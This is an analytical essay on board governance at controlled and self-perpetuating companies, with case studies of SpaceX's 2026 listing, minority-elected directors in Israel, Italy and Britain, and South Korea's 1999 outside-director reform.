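The members of a self-perpetuating board choose their own successors, so no one outside the board elects them. Many nonprofits work this way, since a charity has no shareholders and often no voting members. OpenAI's nonprofit board was self-perpetuating when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. At Anthropic, the trustees who elect some of the company's directors also choose their own successors.

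No owner can dismiss the directors or refuse to renominate them, so they can turn down a profitable plan that conflicts with the organisation's purpose without fearing a shareholder vote. But this protects only the majority of the board, because colleagues can still decline to reappoint a dissenter.

Suppose a nine-member board fills its own seats, three of which come up each year. Five members acting together can fill every seat with people they like within three years. If those five are loyal to the chief executive, the board stops constraining him or her, and nobody outside has the votes to change that. A sceptical majority can use the same power to keep the board sceptical. The choice of the first directors therefore matters more than at a company where shareholders can later replace them.

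People outside the board have some leverage. In the United States, a state's attorney general can sue a charity's directors for misusing its assets or breaching their duties, but poor judgement alone is seldom grounds to remove them. Donors and employees can threaten to leave, but such threats help whoever has their loyalty, who may be the leader the board is supposed to supervise.

Boards of companies with scattered shareholders come close to choosing their own members, because they nominate one candidate per seat and those candidates almost always win. The shareholders still have a power that a charity's donors lack. In 2026, according to Westcott, the activist fund Starboard Value obtained four of the ten seats on TripAdvisor's board in a settlement.

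### Opening up nominations

Proxy access lets shareholders with a large enough stake put their own candidates on the company's ballot, which spares them the cost of a separate campaign. Companies usually let no more than 20 shareholders combine their holdings to qualify. Proxy access gives investors a real choice where ownership is dispersed, but it achieves little at a company with a majority owner, who can vote down any rival candidate.

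Cumulative voting could win public shareholders some seats even at companies with a controlling shareholder, but proposals to adopt it averaged 3% support in 2026, after companies argued that it would seat directors who represent narrow interests. A controller can also block the necessary change to the charter. Unless the law requires it, a controller can likewise block Bebchuk and Hamdani's plan to give public shareholders a say over certain directors.

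Term limits are rare in the United States. Britain has a softer version, under which directors stop counting as independent after nine years, according to Spencer Stuart's *Boards Around the World*. Limits prevent directors from growing too comfortable, and a director in a final term no longer needs renomination, although a controller can still offer that director a post elsewhere. But limits also remove the directors whom Coles and colleagues found most effective. Under a strict nine-year limit, no director who joined the board before the chief executive took office would remain by the chief executive's tenth year. A limit is therefore risky if the leader influences who fills the vacancies, especially if the leader has no term limit.

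Better disclosure would cost little. Ferri and colleagues want companies to publish a yearly table of who recommended each director, and the SEC to enforce its existing rule. Shareholders could then see how many of a board's directors the chief executive had recommended, though minority shareholders at a controlled company still could not outvote the controller.

An outside nominator could go further. A charity whose board picks its own members might let a university or professional association fill some seats, which would add directors the board's majority had not chosen. This works only if the leader cannot replace the nominator or ignore its choices. Search firms meet neither condition, because the company hires them, can reject their candidates and decides whether to use them again.

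## The stock-exchange exemption for controlled companies and the SpaceX listing

Most listed American companies must leave board nominations to independent directors, but a company with a majority owner can opt out of that rule and two others. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, used part of this exemption when it listed in June 2026. Its charter and bylaws protect Musk from the board and other shareholders much more than the exemption does.

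### What the exemption covers

Under New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq rules, a company is "controlled" if one person, group or other company holds more than 50% of the votes for directors, as Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *What is a NYSE Control Company Anyway?* explains. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors or fully independent nominating and pay committees. It still needs a fully independent audit committee, and its independent directors must still meet without management. If it uses the exemption, it must tell shareholders and explain why it qualifies.

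In its commentary on the rule, Nasdaq justifies the exemption by saying that majority shareholders' ownership gives them the right to choose directors and to decide matters such as executives' pay. This makes sense for a parent company that owns 60% of a subsidiary, but less sense for a company with dual-class shares, where a founder with a tenth of the equity can pass the test because it is based on votes.

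Few figures exist on how many eligible companies use the exemption. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* cites a 2024 study that found insiders held most board seats at 3% to 4% of Russell 3000 companies. The 220 majority-controlled companies that Bebchuk and Hamdani identified made up about 7% of the same index in 2016. These counts suggest perhaps half of the eligible companies, or fewer, have boards dominated by insiders. But the years differ, and the comparison misses companies that keep an independent majority and use the exemption only for a committee. Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, has kept a mostly independent board.

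### Votes and seats at SpaceX

SpaceX took over xAI, Musk's AI company, on 2 February 2026. It listed on 12 June and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its preliminary prospectus, put Musk's share of the votes after the listing at 82.4%.

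The charter also gives Class B holders, voting as a separate class, the right to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, as long as any Class B share exists. On a board of eight, that means five directors. Musk holds 91.6% of the Class B shares.

This right greatly reduces the stake Musk needs to keep control. To choose five directors, he only has to hold more Class B shares than the about 477 million held by others. That is less than 4% of the company's shares, compared with the roughly 9.1% a founder would need with ten-vote shares alone. Musk could sell the rest of his shares without strengthening the other Class B holders, because Class B shares generally become Class A shares when sold.

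The prospectus listed eight directors:

| Director | Elected by | Independent, according to the board | Main ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Class B | No | Chief executive and chairman |
| Gwynne Shotwell | Class B | No | President of SpaceX |
| Antonio Gracias | Class B | No | Heads Valor, which leases equipment to xAI; Tesla director until 2021 |
| Donald Harrison | Class B | Yes | Executive at Google, a SpaceX investor |
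| Luke Nosek | Class B | Yes | Co-founded PayPal, as Musk did |
| Ira Ehrenpreis | All shareholders | Yes | Tesla director |
| Randy Glein | All shareholders | Yes | Co-founded DFJ Growth, a SpaceX investor |
| Steve Jurvetson | All shareholders | Yes | Tesla director until 2020 |

SpaceX had five directors who met Nasdaq's independence test, so it did not need the exemption from the rule requiring a majority of independent directors. It used the exemption for its combined pay and nominating committee, whose members are Gracias, Ehrenpreis and Nosek. SpaceX could have filled the committee with independent directors but chose to include Gracias, whose firm, Valor, depends heavily on SpaceX's business. Under three leases with Valor, xAI must pay about $20.2 billion, which SpaceX or a subsidiary guarantees. Business Reporter's *IPO-bound SpaceX’s board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists*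 reports that SpaceX owed Valor about $9 billion at the end of March.

Five days after the listing, SpaceX added a ninth director, Roelof Botha of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, and put him on the audit committee. Botha counts as independent, but he was PayPal's finance chief when Musk was its chief executive, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026). Class B holders still elect five of the nine directors.

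### Removing Musk and suing directors

Under SpaceX's charter, only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. The board therefore lacks the usual power to dismiss the chief executive, and in practice Musk would have to vote for his own removal. A board of sceptical outsiders could still reject his proposals, but he could replace most of its members.

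Shareholders can sometimes sue directors on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. The next year, Texas began to let listed companies set a minimum holding, of up to 3% of the shares, that shareholders must meet alone or together to bring these suits. SpaceX chose the full 3%, worth about $53 billion at the offer price. Tully (2026), in *‘It’s crazy’*, argues that probably only Musk would own enough to sue. According to the prospectus, Valor's funds own almost 4%, which is also enough, but Gracias, who runs them, is on SpaceX's board.

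Anyone who meets the threshold must prove that a director's breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. The bylaws send nearly all shareholder disputes to a Texas business court, or to arbitration if another court refuses to transfer a case there. They also rule out class actions and jury trials. SpaceX acknowledges that courts may refuse to enforce some of these terms, although a federal court has upheld a similar 3% threshold at another Texas company. If courts enforce the terms, SpaceX's directors run little legal risk by approving what Musk wants and could lose their seats if they refuse.

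### How the merger and the pay award went through

Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI when they merged, which created a risk of tunnelling if he owned a larger share of xAI than of SpaceX. The deal reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX was still private, so no exchange rule required independent directors to review it. The prospectus's section on dealings with insiders gives the date of the merger, but not who approved it or whether disinterested directors negotiated the price. SpaceX planned to have an audit committee review such deals, but the committee would not be set up until the company listed, four months after the merger.

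SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds and owns no SpaceX shares, complained to the SEC about the information investors had received on the merger. It wrote that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March, which the June filing did not mention. Musk had posted in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC argued that SpaceX should have considered whether xAI's assets had lost value. A committee negotiating for the other shareholders would have examined this kind of risk, although the departures do not prove that SpaceX overpaid.

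SpaceX had no pay committee, so the full board decided Musk's pay. On 13 January 2026 it granted him 1 billion Class B shares in 15 instalments, tied to market values that now run from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion. Musk earns none of them until SpaceX has also established a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. In March, a grant of about 302 million Class B shares replaced an award Musk had received from xAI. This grant depends on further market-value targets and on data centres in space. In exchange, Musk gave up about 25 million Class A shares that he had already earned.

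These conditions are so demanding that Musk may never own the shares outright, but he can vote them now. By the prospectus's share counts, they carry about a fifth of all the votes. Musk would have had about 78% of the votes without them, but they could preserve his control if he sold his other shares. There are more than twice as many of these unearned shares as Class B shares held by others, so once a ban on sales ends, about a year after the listing, Musk could sell every share he has earned and still elect five directors. He would have to remain employed at SpaceX to keep the awards, but he also controls the vote on his own removal as chief executive.

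### The objections

Three days before the listing, the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, wrote to Musk and the board. In its letter, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), the Council asked for one vote per share or, failing that, for unequal voting rights to end within seven years unless each class of shareholders voted to extend them. It also wanted at least two-thirds of directors to be independent, fully independent committees, and either an independent chair or a lead independent director with authority over agendas and the information that directors receive.

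Botha's appointment soon brought the board to six independent directors out of nine, exactly two-thirds, under Nasdaq's definition of independence, though the Council's is stricter. Musk could still choose and remove directors, so the appointment did little to address the Council's main complaint that public shareholders could not hold the board to account.

*Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, by Bebchuk and Kastiel, argues that investors who think nobody could run the company better can trust Musk to increase its value and still doubt that he will share the gains fairly. The charter lets Musk give his other companies business opportunities that were offered to SpaceX, and his votes would help him secure huge pay awards or deals between SpaceX and those companies that favour him. He also has no duty to give SpaceX any particular amount of his time. Tesla has no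 such requirement either, and while running it he spent long periods buying Twitter and then working for the government.

Musk's talent and incentives may also change. Bebchuk and Kastiel doubt that anyone can be sure a leader who suits the job at 54 will still suit it at 84, and control could pass to heirs or trustees whom the prospectus does not name. If Musk sold most of his shares, he would bear only a small part of the losses from his mistakes. In a later article, Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that a failing controller may not step aside, even to protect his or her own wealth, because he or she may not recognise the decline or may prefer to keep the benefits of control while other shareholders bear most of the losses. Sumner Redstone, who built the media company Viacom, kept control into his nineties, when he reportedly could not speak or write clearly.

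Bebchuk was an expert witness in the lawsuit over Musk's pay at Tesla. But most of the objections concern what Musk could do rather than his past conduct, and readers can check them against SpaceX's own documents.

### The case for founder control

SpaceX published its terms before anyone bought shares in the listing. Chatman (2026), in *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance*, points out that American securities law mostly requires companies to disclose risks and lets investors decide whether to accept them. If investors expect Musk's freedom to make their shares worth 10% less, they can pay 10% less for them, so the existing owners, including Musk, bear the expected cost.

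This argument works best for investors who read the terms and can refuse to buy. Chatman accepts that index funds may have to hold SpaceX once it joins the indexes they track, whatever its governance. A low listing price also cannot compensate for every later risk, because buyers have to guess how a controller will behave over the following decades.

Goshen and Hamdani (2016) offer a stronger defence of founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*. They argue that a founder may see value in a plan that investors don't yet recognise, and be unable to prove it to them. Suppose a project will lose money for eight years and then earn a fortune. If investors can replace the founder in year four, they may end the project before it succeeds, even if everyone is honest. Control lets the founder continue, and if the founder is right, all shareholders gain in proportion to their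 holdings. Independent directors could do harm here if they share the market's doubts and act on them.

SpaceX's plans for Mars and for data centres in space seem to fit this description. But the argument justifies control over strategy, not taking value from other shareholders. Goshen and Hamdani themselves want the law to protect investors against self-dealing. A founder could keep the final say on rockets while independent directors decided whether to buy the founder's other company and at what price. The case for founder control therefore does little to justify the restrictions on lawsuits or the presence of a major lessor to the company on its pay committee.

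### Independent boards in 22 countries

Some controlling shareholders appoint independent directors voluntarily. In *Does Board Independence Matter in Companies with a Controlling Shareholder?*, Dahya, Dimitrov and McConnell (2009) studied about 800 companies with controlling shareholders in 22 countries and found that companies were worth more when their boards were more independent of the controlling shareholder. The link was especially strong in countries whose laws gave minority shareholders fewer rights, as one would expect if directors partly made up for weak legal protection.

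The study does not show that independent directors caused the higher values, because the controllers chose how independent their boards were. Dahya and colleagues conclude that a controller is most likely to want an independent board if the company has major growth opportunities and needs outside shareholders to pay for them. Growth opportunities also raise a company's value whether or not its board is independent.

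Suppose two family companies each own factories worth $100 million. One has a promising new product that raises its market value to $150 million, and it appoints independent directors to reassure the investors who will fund production. The other has no new product, needs no money and keeps relatives on its board. The company with independent directors would be worth $50 million more even if those directors had added nothing. Researchers can adjust for past growth and similar measures, but these may not capture what a controller knows about the company's prospects.

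The controllers' choices are still some evidence that independent directors matter. An owner who wants to raise money would gain little from appointing them if investors thought they made no difference. But owners have this reason to appoint them only if investors demand reassurance, and SpaceX raised a record sum while Musk kept control of who sits on its board.

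## Directors elected or approved by minority shareholders

Israel, Italy and the United Kingdom give public shareholders a legal say over some of the directors at companies with a controlling shareholder. Bebchuk and Hamdani use the term "enhanced-independence directors" for independent directors whose election or retention depends at least partly on public shareholders.

### The case for a second electorate

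Bebchuk and Hamdani argue that because the controller decides who sits on the board, even a director with no other ties to the controller has a reason to please them. The director gains little by pleasing public shareholders, because the controller can keep a director in office even if most public shareholders want that director to leave.

Most directors can work out for themselves that opposing the controller could lose them their seats, so the controller does not have to threaten them. Threats do happen. At the fruit company Dole Food, the controlling shareholder and one of his executives forced out an outside director who had opposed the controller's plan for the company to buy back shares. But a well-advised controller would give some other reason for dropping a director.

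In companies without a controller, American regulators took nominations away from chief executives because they thought even informal influence over the choice of directors weakened supervision. A controller's power over that choice is absolute, so it should worry regulators more.

Bebchuk and Hamdani argue only that a legal system that relies on directors to approve a controller's deals should let public shareholders influence who those directors are. They leave open whether courts, regulators or shareholder votes would protect better against tunnelling than independent directors do. A critic could object that most directors are honest and care about their duties. Bebchuk and Hamdani answer that if honesty were enough, much of company law would be unnecessary. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't establish how strongly the wish for re-election affects what directors do.

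### Who nominates, elects, renews and dismisses

Shareholders decide whether to elect a director, whether to re-elect the director when the term ends and whether to dismiss the director before then. Public shareholders can have no say, a veto or sole power over each of these three decisions, which gives 27 possible systems. The table is based on Bebchuk and Hamdani's comparison of five real systems.

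| System | First election | Renewal | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, usual rule | Controller decides | Controller decides | Controller decides |
| United Kingdom | Public shareholders can force a second vote | Public shareholders can force a second vote | Controller decides |
| Italy | Public shareholders fill at least one seat | Same, through a new list | Controller decides |
| Israel | Public shareholders have a veto | Public shareholders can renew alone | Public shareholders have a veto |
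| American Stock Exchange, 1976 | Holders of low-vote shares fill a quarter of seats | Same holders decide | Same holders decide |

If a controller has 60% of the votes and minority shareholders have a veto, a candidate needs a majority of all votes and a majority of those cast by holders of the other 40%. The veto keeps out the controller's obvious allies, but the controller can also block any candidate, so directors still have to please both sides. Bebchuk and Hamdani expect the controller to benefit more from this arrangement. The controller has seen how a director behaves in the boardroom and has enough money at stake to investigate new candidates, while scattered investors will probably use their veto only in glaring cases.

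Giving public shareholders the sole power to elect a director removes the director's reason to please the controller, but controllers object that the person elected could be incompetent or disruptive. Bebchuk and Hamdani therefore suggest a compromise for places that want to move gradually. The controller and the public shareholders would both have to approve a new director, after which only the public shareholders could renew or end the appointment. The controller could reject candidates it considered unsuitable but would have no power over the director afterward, though the director might still feel grateful for the initial approval.

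Protection from dismissal matters under every version, because a controller who can remove a director mid-term can undo the election. The right to nominate matters less when the controller has a veto, since few investors will pay to promote a candidate the controller can reject. It is crucial when public shareholders alone elect directors, because the controller's candidate will win by default if nobody else proposes one.

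Term limits weaken a controller's influence over directors the controller picks. If public shareholders pick the directors, a limit only removes directors who were doing what those shareholders wanted. Under the compromise, a limit protects the controller, who might otherwise have to keep a director for decades after accepting him or her once.

Bebchuk and Hamdani want at least two directors elected or approved by minority shareholders on a board, but never a majority. These directors could block deals in which the controller's interests conflict with those of public shareholders, but they would have no special power over other decisions. The controller would still set strategy, which is consistent with Goshen and Hamdani's defence of founder control.

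The American Stock Exchange, then a smaller rival of the New York exchange, tried a stronger version in 1976. It let companies with dual-class shares list if holders of the low-vote shares could elect a quarter of the board. The rule lapsed in the mid-1980s, but 26 dual-class companies, including the New York Times Company, still had a structure that met it in 2012. At least some controllers are apparently willing to accept directors they did not choose.

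### Israel's external directors and votes on pay

Israeli public companies must have at least two "external directors" who are independent of the controlling shareholder. Each may serve up to three three-year terms. Public shareholders can veto a candidate's first election and later re-elect a sitting external director against the controlling shareholder's wishes.

Bebchuk and Hamdani are partly assessing their own work here. Hamdani chaired a government committee on the subject between 2006 and 2008, with Bebchuk as its adviser, and Bebchuk advised another in 2011 and 2012. They had recommended letting public shareholders appoint these directors, not just veto them.

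Bebchuk and Hamdani cite a 2012 article that raises a problem for the scheme. In it, Hamdani and Yishay Yafeh reported that Israel's institutional investors, such as pension and mutual funds, did not vote on directors even where the law let them veto the controller's candidates. Bebchuk and Hamdani suggest that turnout may depend on whether the law requires institutions to vote. Without such a duty, institutions may seldom use their veto.

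Israeli minority shareholders also gained a more direct power in 2011, when a reform let them veto the pay of controllers and their relatives who worked as executives. Fried, Kamar and Yafeh (2020) found in *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling* that the reform held down these executives' pay. Some of the executives quit or began working without pay, in circumstances suggesting that shareholders would have rejected their pay.

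This is stronger evidence of constraint than a count of rejected proposals would be, because controllers changed their behaviour before losing a vote. But the votes were on pay, not on the directors who approve it. Pay is also easier to judge than a director, because investors can compare it with what other executives earn, but they rarely know what a director said in a closed meeting. And a controller who loses a salary might take money out of the company in other ways.

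### Italy's minority lists

Italian shareholders vote for lists of candidates, or slates, instead of individuals. Suppose a board has nine seats, and the controller's list wins 60% of the votes, a list from investment funds wins 35% and a third list wins 5%. The controller's list may take eight seats, but at least one must go to the funds' list because it is the most popular minority list. The shareholders behind that list must not have any links, even indirect ones, to those who presented or voted for the winning list.

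Shareholders can submit a list only if they hold a minimum stake, which the market regulator, Consob, sets at between 0.5% and 4.5%, according to Strampelli. In 2017, 96 of Italy's 242 listed companies had at least one director from a minority list.

Assogestioni, the association of investment managers, does much of this work. A committee of fund managers picks candidates from a shortlist that an outside adviser draws up. To avoid conflicts of interest, the committee may not choose anyone who has held a senior post at an investment manager within the past year. In 2017 the association's candidates won 74 posts at 32 companies, including places on the separate panels of auditors that Italian companies have.

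The funds that submit these lists usually hold no more than 3.5% of the votes cast, yet the lists often receive more than 30%, and sometimes around half. Foreign investors provide much of this support. More of them began to take part after 2010, when a change in the law let shareholders vote without keeping their shares until the meeting. At a few companies whose main owner held less than half the votes, the funds' list received the most votes. But the funds do not want to run companies and never propose enough candidates to fill half the board, so most of the seats still went to the losing lists.

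The best evidence on how these directors behave is a study of boardroom dissent by Piergaetano Marchetti and colleagues, which Strampelli describes. It found that directors from minority lists were more likely to dissent than those appointed by the controlling shareholder. Investors may pick more combative people, or people may speak more freely when they don't owe their seat to the controller. Either explanation would count in the system's favour. But Strampelli calls dissent only a rough proxy for independence of mind. It is also a poor measure of results, because a board can record one director's objection and approve the deal anyway.

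Under Italian law, a board committee of independent directors must approve any significant deal with a related party, including the controller. A minority director who sits on that committee has more influence over these deals than one vote in nine would give. However, the controller can dismiss a minority director before the term ends.

### Britain's double vote

In 2014, Britain introduced a separate vote for public shareholders at companies in what was then the "premium" category of the London market. The rules define a controlling shareholder as anyone who controls at least 30% of the votes, alone or with allies. To be elected or re-elected, an independent director needs the support of a majority of all shareholders and a majority of the independent ones, meaning those not connected with the controller.

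The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates listings, rewrote its rules in July 2024 to attract more companies to London. CMS's *Changes to the UK Listing Rules* explains that the regulator kept the double vote but no longer requires a company to sign an agreement with its controlling shareholder to protect the company's independence. The regulator now relies more on disclosure. For example, if the controller proposes a resolution that a director thinks is meant to get round the listing rules, the company must tell shareholders the director's opinion.

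Against a controller with more than half the votes, the double vote only delays the result by about three months. Under the FCA's *UKLR 6.2 Requirements with continuing application*, a company whose candidate fails can propose the same person again 90 to 120 days later. The candidate then needs only a majority of all shareholders, including the controller. A sitting director can stay on in the meantime. Bebchuk and Hamdani nonetheless classify the British system as a veto. The rule can do more to constrain an owner with 30% or 40%, who may need other shareholders' support in the second vote. Founders with dual-class shares have an advantage because, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Publication of Final UK Listing Rules*, they may use their extra votes to elect independent directors.

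At the retailer Sports Direct, for example, the founder, Mike Ashley, owned 55% of the shares. In September 2016, independent shareholders cast more than half of their votes against the chairman, Keith Hellawell, after scandals that included the treatment of warehouse staff. The company held a second vote in January 2017. Retail Gazette's *Sports Direct chairman Keith Hellawell successfully reappointed* (2017) reports that 54% of independent shareholders opposed him again, but that he kept his post with 80.92% of all votes.

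The protest still led Hellawell to promise that he would resign if minority shareholders rejected him at the next annual meeting, according to HuffPost UK's *Sports Direct Keith Hellawell Stays As Chairman Despite Shareholder Revolt*. His promise gave them a veto that the rules did not. At that meeting, in September 2017, he won with 53% of the vote, according to Issuer Direct's *Sports Direct Chairman Beats Activist Investors in Rematch* (2017). That figure must refer to independent shareholders, because Ashley alone held more than 53% of the shares.

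Independent shareholders at Mountview Estates, a London property company, opposed directors even more strongly. Morningstar's *Mountview Estates sees shareholder discontent at AGM* reports that 75% and 79% of their votes went against two directors, one of them the chair. Among all shareholders, opposition was only 33% and 35%, so both directors could expect to win a second vote. The two British cases show that public shareholders sometimes vote against directors in large numbers, which Israeli institutions did not do. Two cases are too few to show how often British controlling shareholders override other investors, or how many choose more acceptable candidates to avoid a public defeat.

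### Apathy and capture

Investors may have good reasons not to look for better directors. If an index fund, which buys every share in a market index, spends money on finding them, rival funds that own the same shares gain just as much and spend nothing. If the first fund raises its fees to cover the cost, its customers can move to a cheaper fund with identical holdings. Bebchuk and Hamdani reply that even a rarely used vote can deter a controller, because investors may start using it if the controller takes too much. Strampelli finds this too optimistic, at least where investors have to propose candidates themselves. He prefers the Italian solution, in which funds share the cost through an association, and suggests that the Council of Institutional Investors could play a similar role in the United States.

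If most investors stay passive, an active one may gain too much influence. Activist hedge funds have more to gain from board seats than index funds do, because their managers keep a share of the profits. Some activist funds also pay their nominees bonuses tied to the company's share price, which can make a director favour a quick gain over the company's long-term health.

Bebchuk and Hamdani doubt that a fund could abuse this system, since its candidate would need the support of most public shareholders, who would lose from any disruption. This safeguard is weaker when turnout is low. In their example, the controller has 60% of the shares and one large investor has 8%. If all the public shareholders vote, the investor needs allies with just over 12% of the company. If public shareholders with only 15% of the company vote, including the investor, its 8% is a majority of the minority votes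 cast.

Cumulative voting, which South Korea has also tried, carries a greater risk of this kind. It lets a large minority holder win a seat even if most other public shareholders object, which is one reason Bebchuk and Hamdani prefer a separate majority vote. They take no firm position on whether directors should also have to be independent of the investor who nominated them. Such a rule would limit favouritism but could also exclude people with a strong reason to watch the controller. Some studies have found that where large shareholders sit on the board, chief executives are paid less and are more likely to lose their jobs after poor results.

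### Conflict on the board and too few seats

Directors who answer to different voters may trust each other less, and managers may tell them less. Bebchuk and Hamdani think some loss of harmony is worth accepting, because a board that always agrees offers little protection when the controller wants to sell something to the company. The risk of losing information is harder to dismiss, since a controller has more reason to withhold documents from directors who are likely to oppose it. Strampelli proposes giving these directors a right to all relevant information about deals with the controller, and publishing more of their views so that outsiders can judge their work.

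One or two directors cannot outvote the rest of the board. They can protect investors only if a deal needs their consent, which is why Bebchuk and Hamdani would give them a veto over conflicted deals. Directors without a veto may achieve little. By 2018, an investors' association in Russia had used cumulative voting to help place more than 30 independent directors at 25 companies. Strampelli doubts that they could restrain controlling shareholders, and cites a 2014 study that found independent directors in Russia did not seem to protect minority investors.

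A veto over conflicted deals also requires somebody to decide which deals are conflicted. This is easy when a company rents an office from its controller, but harder with a deal such as SpaceX's merger with xAI, which was both conflicted and a major strategic decision. A director with the power to veto the merger over an unfair price could also have blocked the strategy.

### A vote on directors instead of deals

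Since March 2025, Delaware law has let ordinary independent directors shield most of a controller's deals from close court review by approving them. The main exception is a buyout of the public shareholders, which must also win a majority-of-the-minority vote. In *How to Control Controller Conflicts*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025) argue that this distinction makes no sense, because the reasons for not trusting directors who depend on the controller with a buyout also apply to loans and pay awards. These directors may be less reliable on smaller matters, since investors watch those less closely and a bad decision does less damage to a director's reputation.

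Bebchuk and Kastiel would require a separate vote of public shareholders wherever the law already calls for a shareholder vote, as it does for mergers, charter changes and reincorporation in another state. Shareholders are voting anyway, so counting the public's votes separately costs little. Other decisions are less suited to a vote, because few investors could judge whether a company should drop a lawsuit against its controller, and voting on every contract would be slow and expensive. For these matters, they would also accept the approval of directors whom public shareholders had themselves approved, ideally every year, so that one vote on a director could replace many votes on deals.

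Public shareholders might simply approve whomever the controller proposes. Tesla's investors, for example, did not significantly oppose the directors whose decisions on Musk's pay a court later reviewed. Bebchuk and Kastiel reply that those votes had no legal consequences, and that investors would vote more carefully if their approval let directors shield a controller's deals from the courts. Directors who did the job badly might also struggle to win approval at other controlled companies.

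This is plausible, but the Israeli experience counts against it. Institutions there stayed away from director elections even though their votes could have blocked the controller's candidates. The reply is also weaker when the chief executive is a superstar, because investors may knowingly choose directors who will not upset them.

Even good directors chosen by minority shareholders answer to investors, and the wider public has no vote. If a risky product would enrich all shareholders in proportion to their holdings but harm people outside the company, the interests of the controller and the public shareholders don't conflict, so Bebchuk and Hamdani's plan would give these directors no special power to stop it. They might also resist a controller who wanted to give up profits for the public's benefit, since the investors who renew their terms would bear part of the cost.

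## South Korea's 1999 requirement for outside directors

South Korea let controlling families largely decide who was elected to company boards, but in 1999 it required large companies to fill half their board seats with outside directors. Because the law applied only to companies above a certain size, it gave researchers one of the best natural experiments on the value of outside directors at family-controlled companies.

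### Chaebol and the crisis of 1997

A chaebol is a group of companies, such as Samsung or Hyundai, that one family controls mainly through shares the companies hold in each other. The families directly own an average of only 3.5% of their groups' shares, as Kim Hyun-gu (2026) reports in *Owner Families Hold 3.5% of Large Groups*. Together with their companies and other insiders, they hold 61.4%.

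Suppose a family owns 30% of company A, which owns 40% of B, which owns 40% of C. The family can dominate C with B's 40% of the votes, but its economic interest in C is only 4.8% (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4). If C overpays A by $100 million, the family gains $30 million through A and loses $4.8 million through C.

In 1997 several heavily indebted chaebol collapsed, foreign lenders withdrew their money, and the government needed a rescue led by the International Monetary Fund. The groups had borrowed to expand, often into unprofitable businesses, and hardly any had outside directors who might have objected. Company law did not allow a board to form an audit committee.

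The government's first reform, in 1998, required every listed company to give outsiders at least a quarter of its board seats. The 1999 law required companies with assets above 2 trillion won, then about $2 billion, to have at least 50% outside directors, a committee to nominate them, and an audit committee with an outside chair and at least two-thirds outside members. The committees had to be in place by the annual meetings of spring 2000, and the 50% rule applied a year later. At the end of 1998, only one of 51 large companies had a board that was half outsiders.

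### The share-price jump of 1999

Black and Kim (2011), in *The effect of board structure on firm value*, estimated what the law was worth to investors by comparing how the shares of companies above and below the size threshold moved on the days when news of the law came out.

Black and Kim searched Korean newspapers for those days and found three main announcements. Over the summer investors expected a threshold of 1 trillion won, and the government did not settle on 2 trillion until the autumn. So Black and Kim compared 54 companies that had assets of 1 to 4 trillion won with 47 that had 0.5 to 1 trillion. For the first announcement, which concerned chaebol rather than large companies, they compared chaebol companies with others. The gains in the table are measured from two trading days before each announcement to three days after it.

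| Date in 1999 | News | Who gained | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 June | Reform will focus on how chaebol are governed | Chaebol companies | 4.7% |
| 2 July | "Large" companies will need audit committees | Companies above 1 trillion won | 4.2% |
| 25 August | Large companies will need 50% outside directors | Companies above 1 trillion won | 4.1% |

From the start of June to the end of August, the larger companies gained about 16% relative to the smaller ones. The August gain was no smaller, at 6.4%, when Black and Kim counted only the 18 larger companies closest in size to the comparison group, those with 1 to 1.5 trillion won in assets.

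The chaebol's trade association opposed the reform and got the threshold raised to 2 trillion won, which spared 31 of the 54 companies. The 54 companies as a group still kept their gains until the end of the year, which complicates the comparison. Investors may have expected the spared companies to grow past the threshold or to adopt similar boards voluntarily.

A second test avoids the problem by using the final threshold. Between May and December 1999, Tobin's Q rose about 14% more at companies with 2 to 8 trillion won in assets than at those with 0.5 to 2 trillion. For a typical large company, that implies a 46% rise in the share price. Such a company had a Q of 0.97, made up of 0.68 in debt and 0.29 in shares, and a 14% rise adds about 0.135 to Q, all of which goes to the shares. But the study's standard error implies a range for the share price rise from about 10% to almost 90%, so the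 16% from the event study is a safer guide.

Black and Kim then looked for other explanations. They checked 81 other seven-month periods between 1996 and 2004 and found no similar advantage for large companies over mid-sized ones in any of them. Large companies in six other East Asian markets did not gain that summer, so a regional recovery is unlikely to be the cause. The profits of large Korean companies did not improve in 1999 either. The gap in value lasted until the end of 2004, by which time investors had watched the new boards at work for several years.

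Another possibility is that investors welcomed the law as a sign of tougher government supervision of big business. Black and Kim reply that smaller companies which adopted the same reforms voluntarily rose in value by a similar amount, about 11%, although they had no reason to expect extra supervision. Reaching 50% outside directors went with an 8% higher Q, and exceeding 50% with another 6%. But those companies chose their boards, so reverse causation could explain part of their gain. (Kim also had ties to a research centre that advised an investment fund which bought into small Korean companies and pressed them to add outside directors.)

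The study cannot show whether companies became more productive or value moved from the families to the public shareholders. A share price measures the value of a minority share, which rises when a family can no longer overcharge its listed company, but the family loses what the other shareholders gain. The chaebol's opposition to the law suggests that the families did not expect a net gain.

### Did tunnelling fall?

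If the new directors were expected to limit tunnelling, the companies whose controllers could profit most from it should have gained the most. Black, Jang and colleagues tested this in *Why Does Corporate Governance Affect Firm Value* (2015), using an index of expropriation risk. For each chaebol company, they compared the family's economic stake in the company with the family's stakes in the affiliates it traded with. The index is positive when the family owns more of the trading partners than of the company, as it does when C buys from A in the example above.

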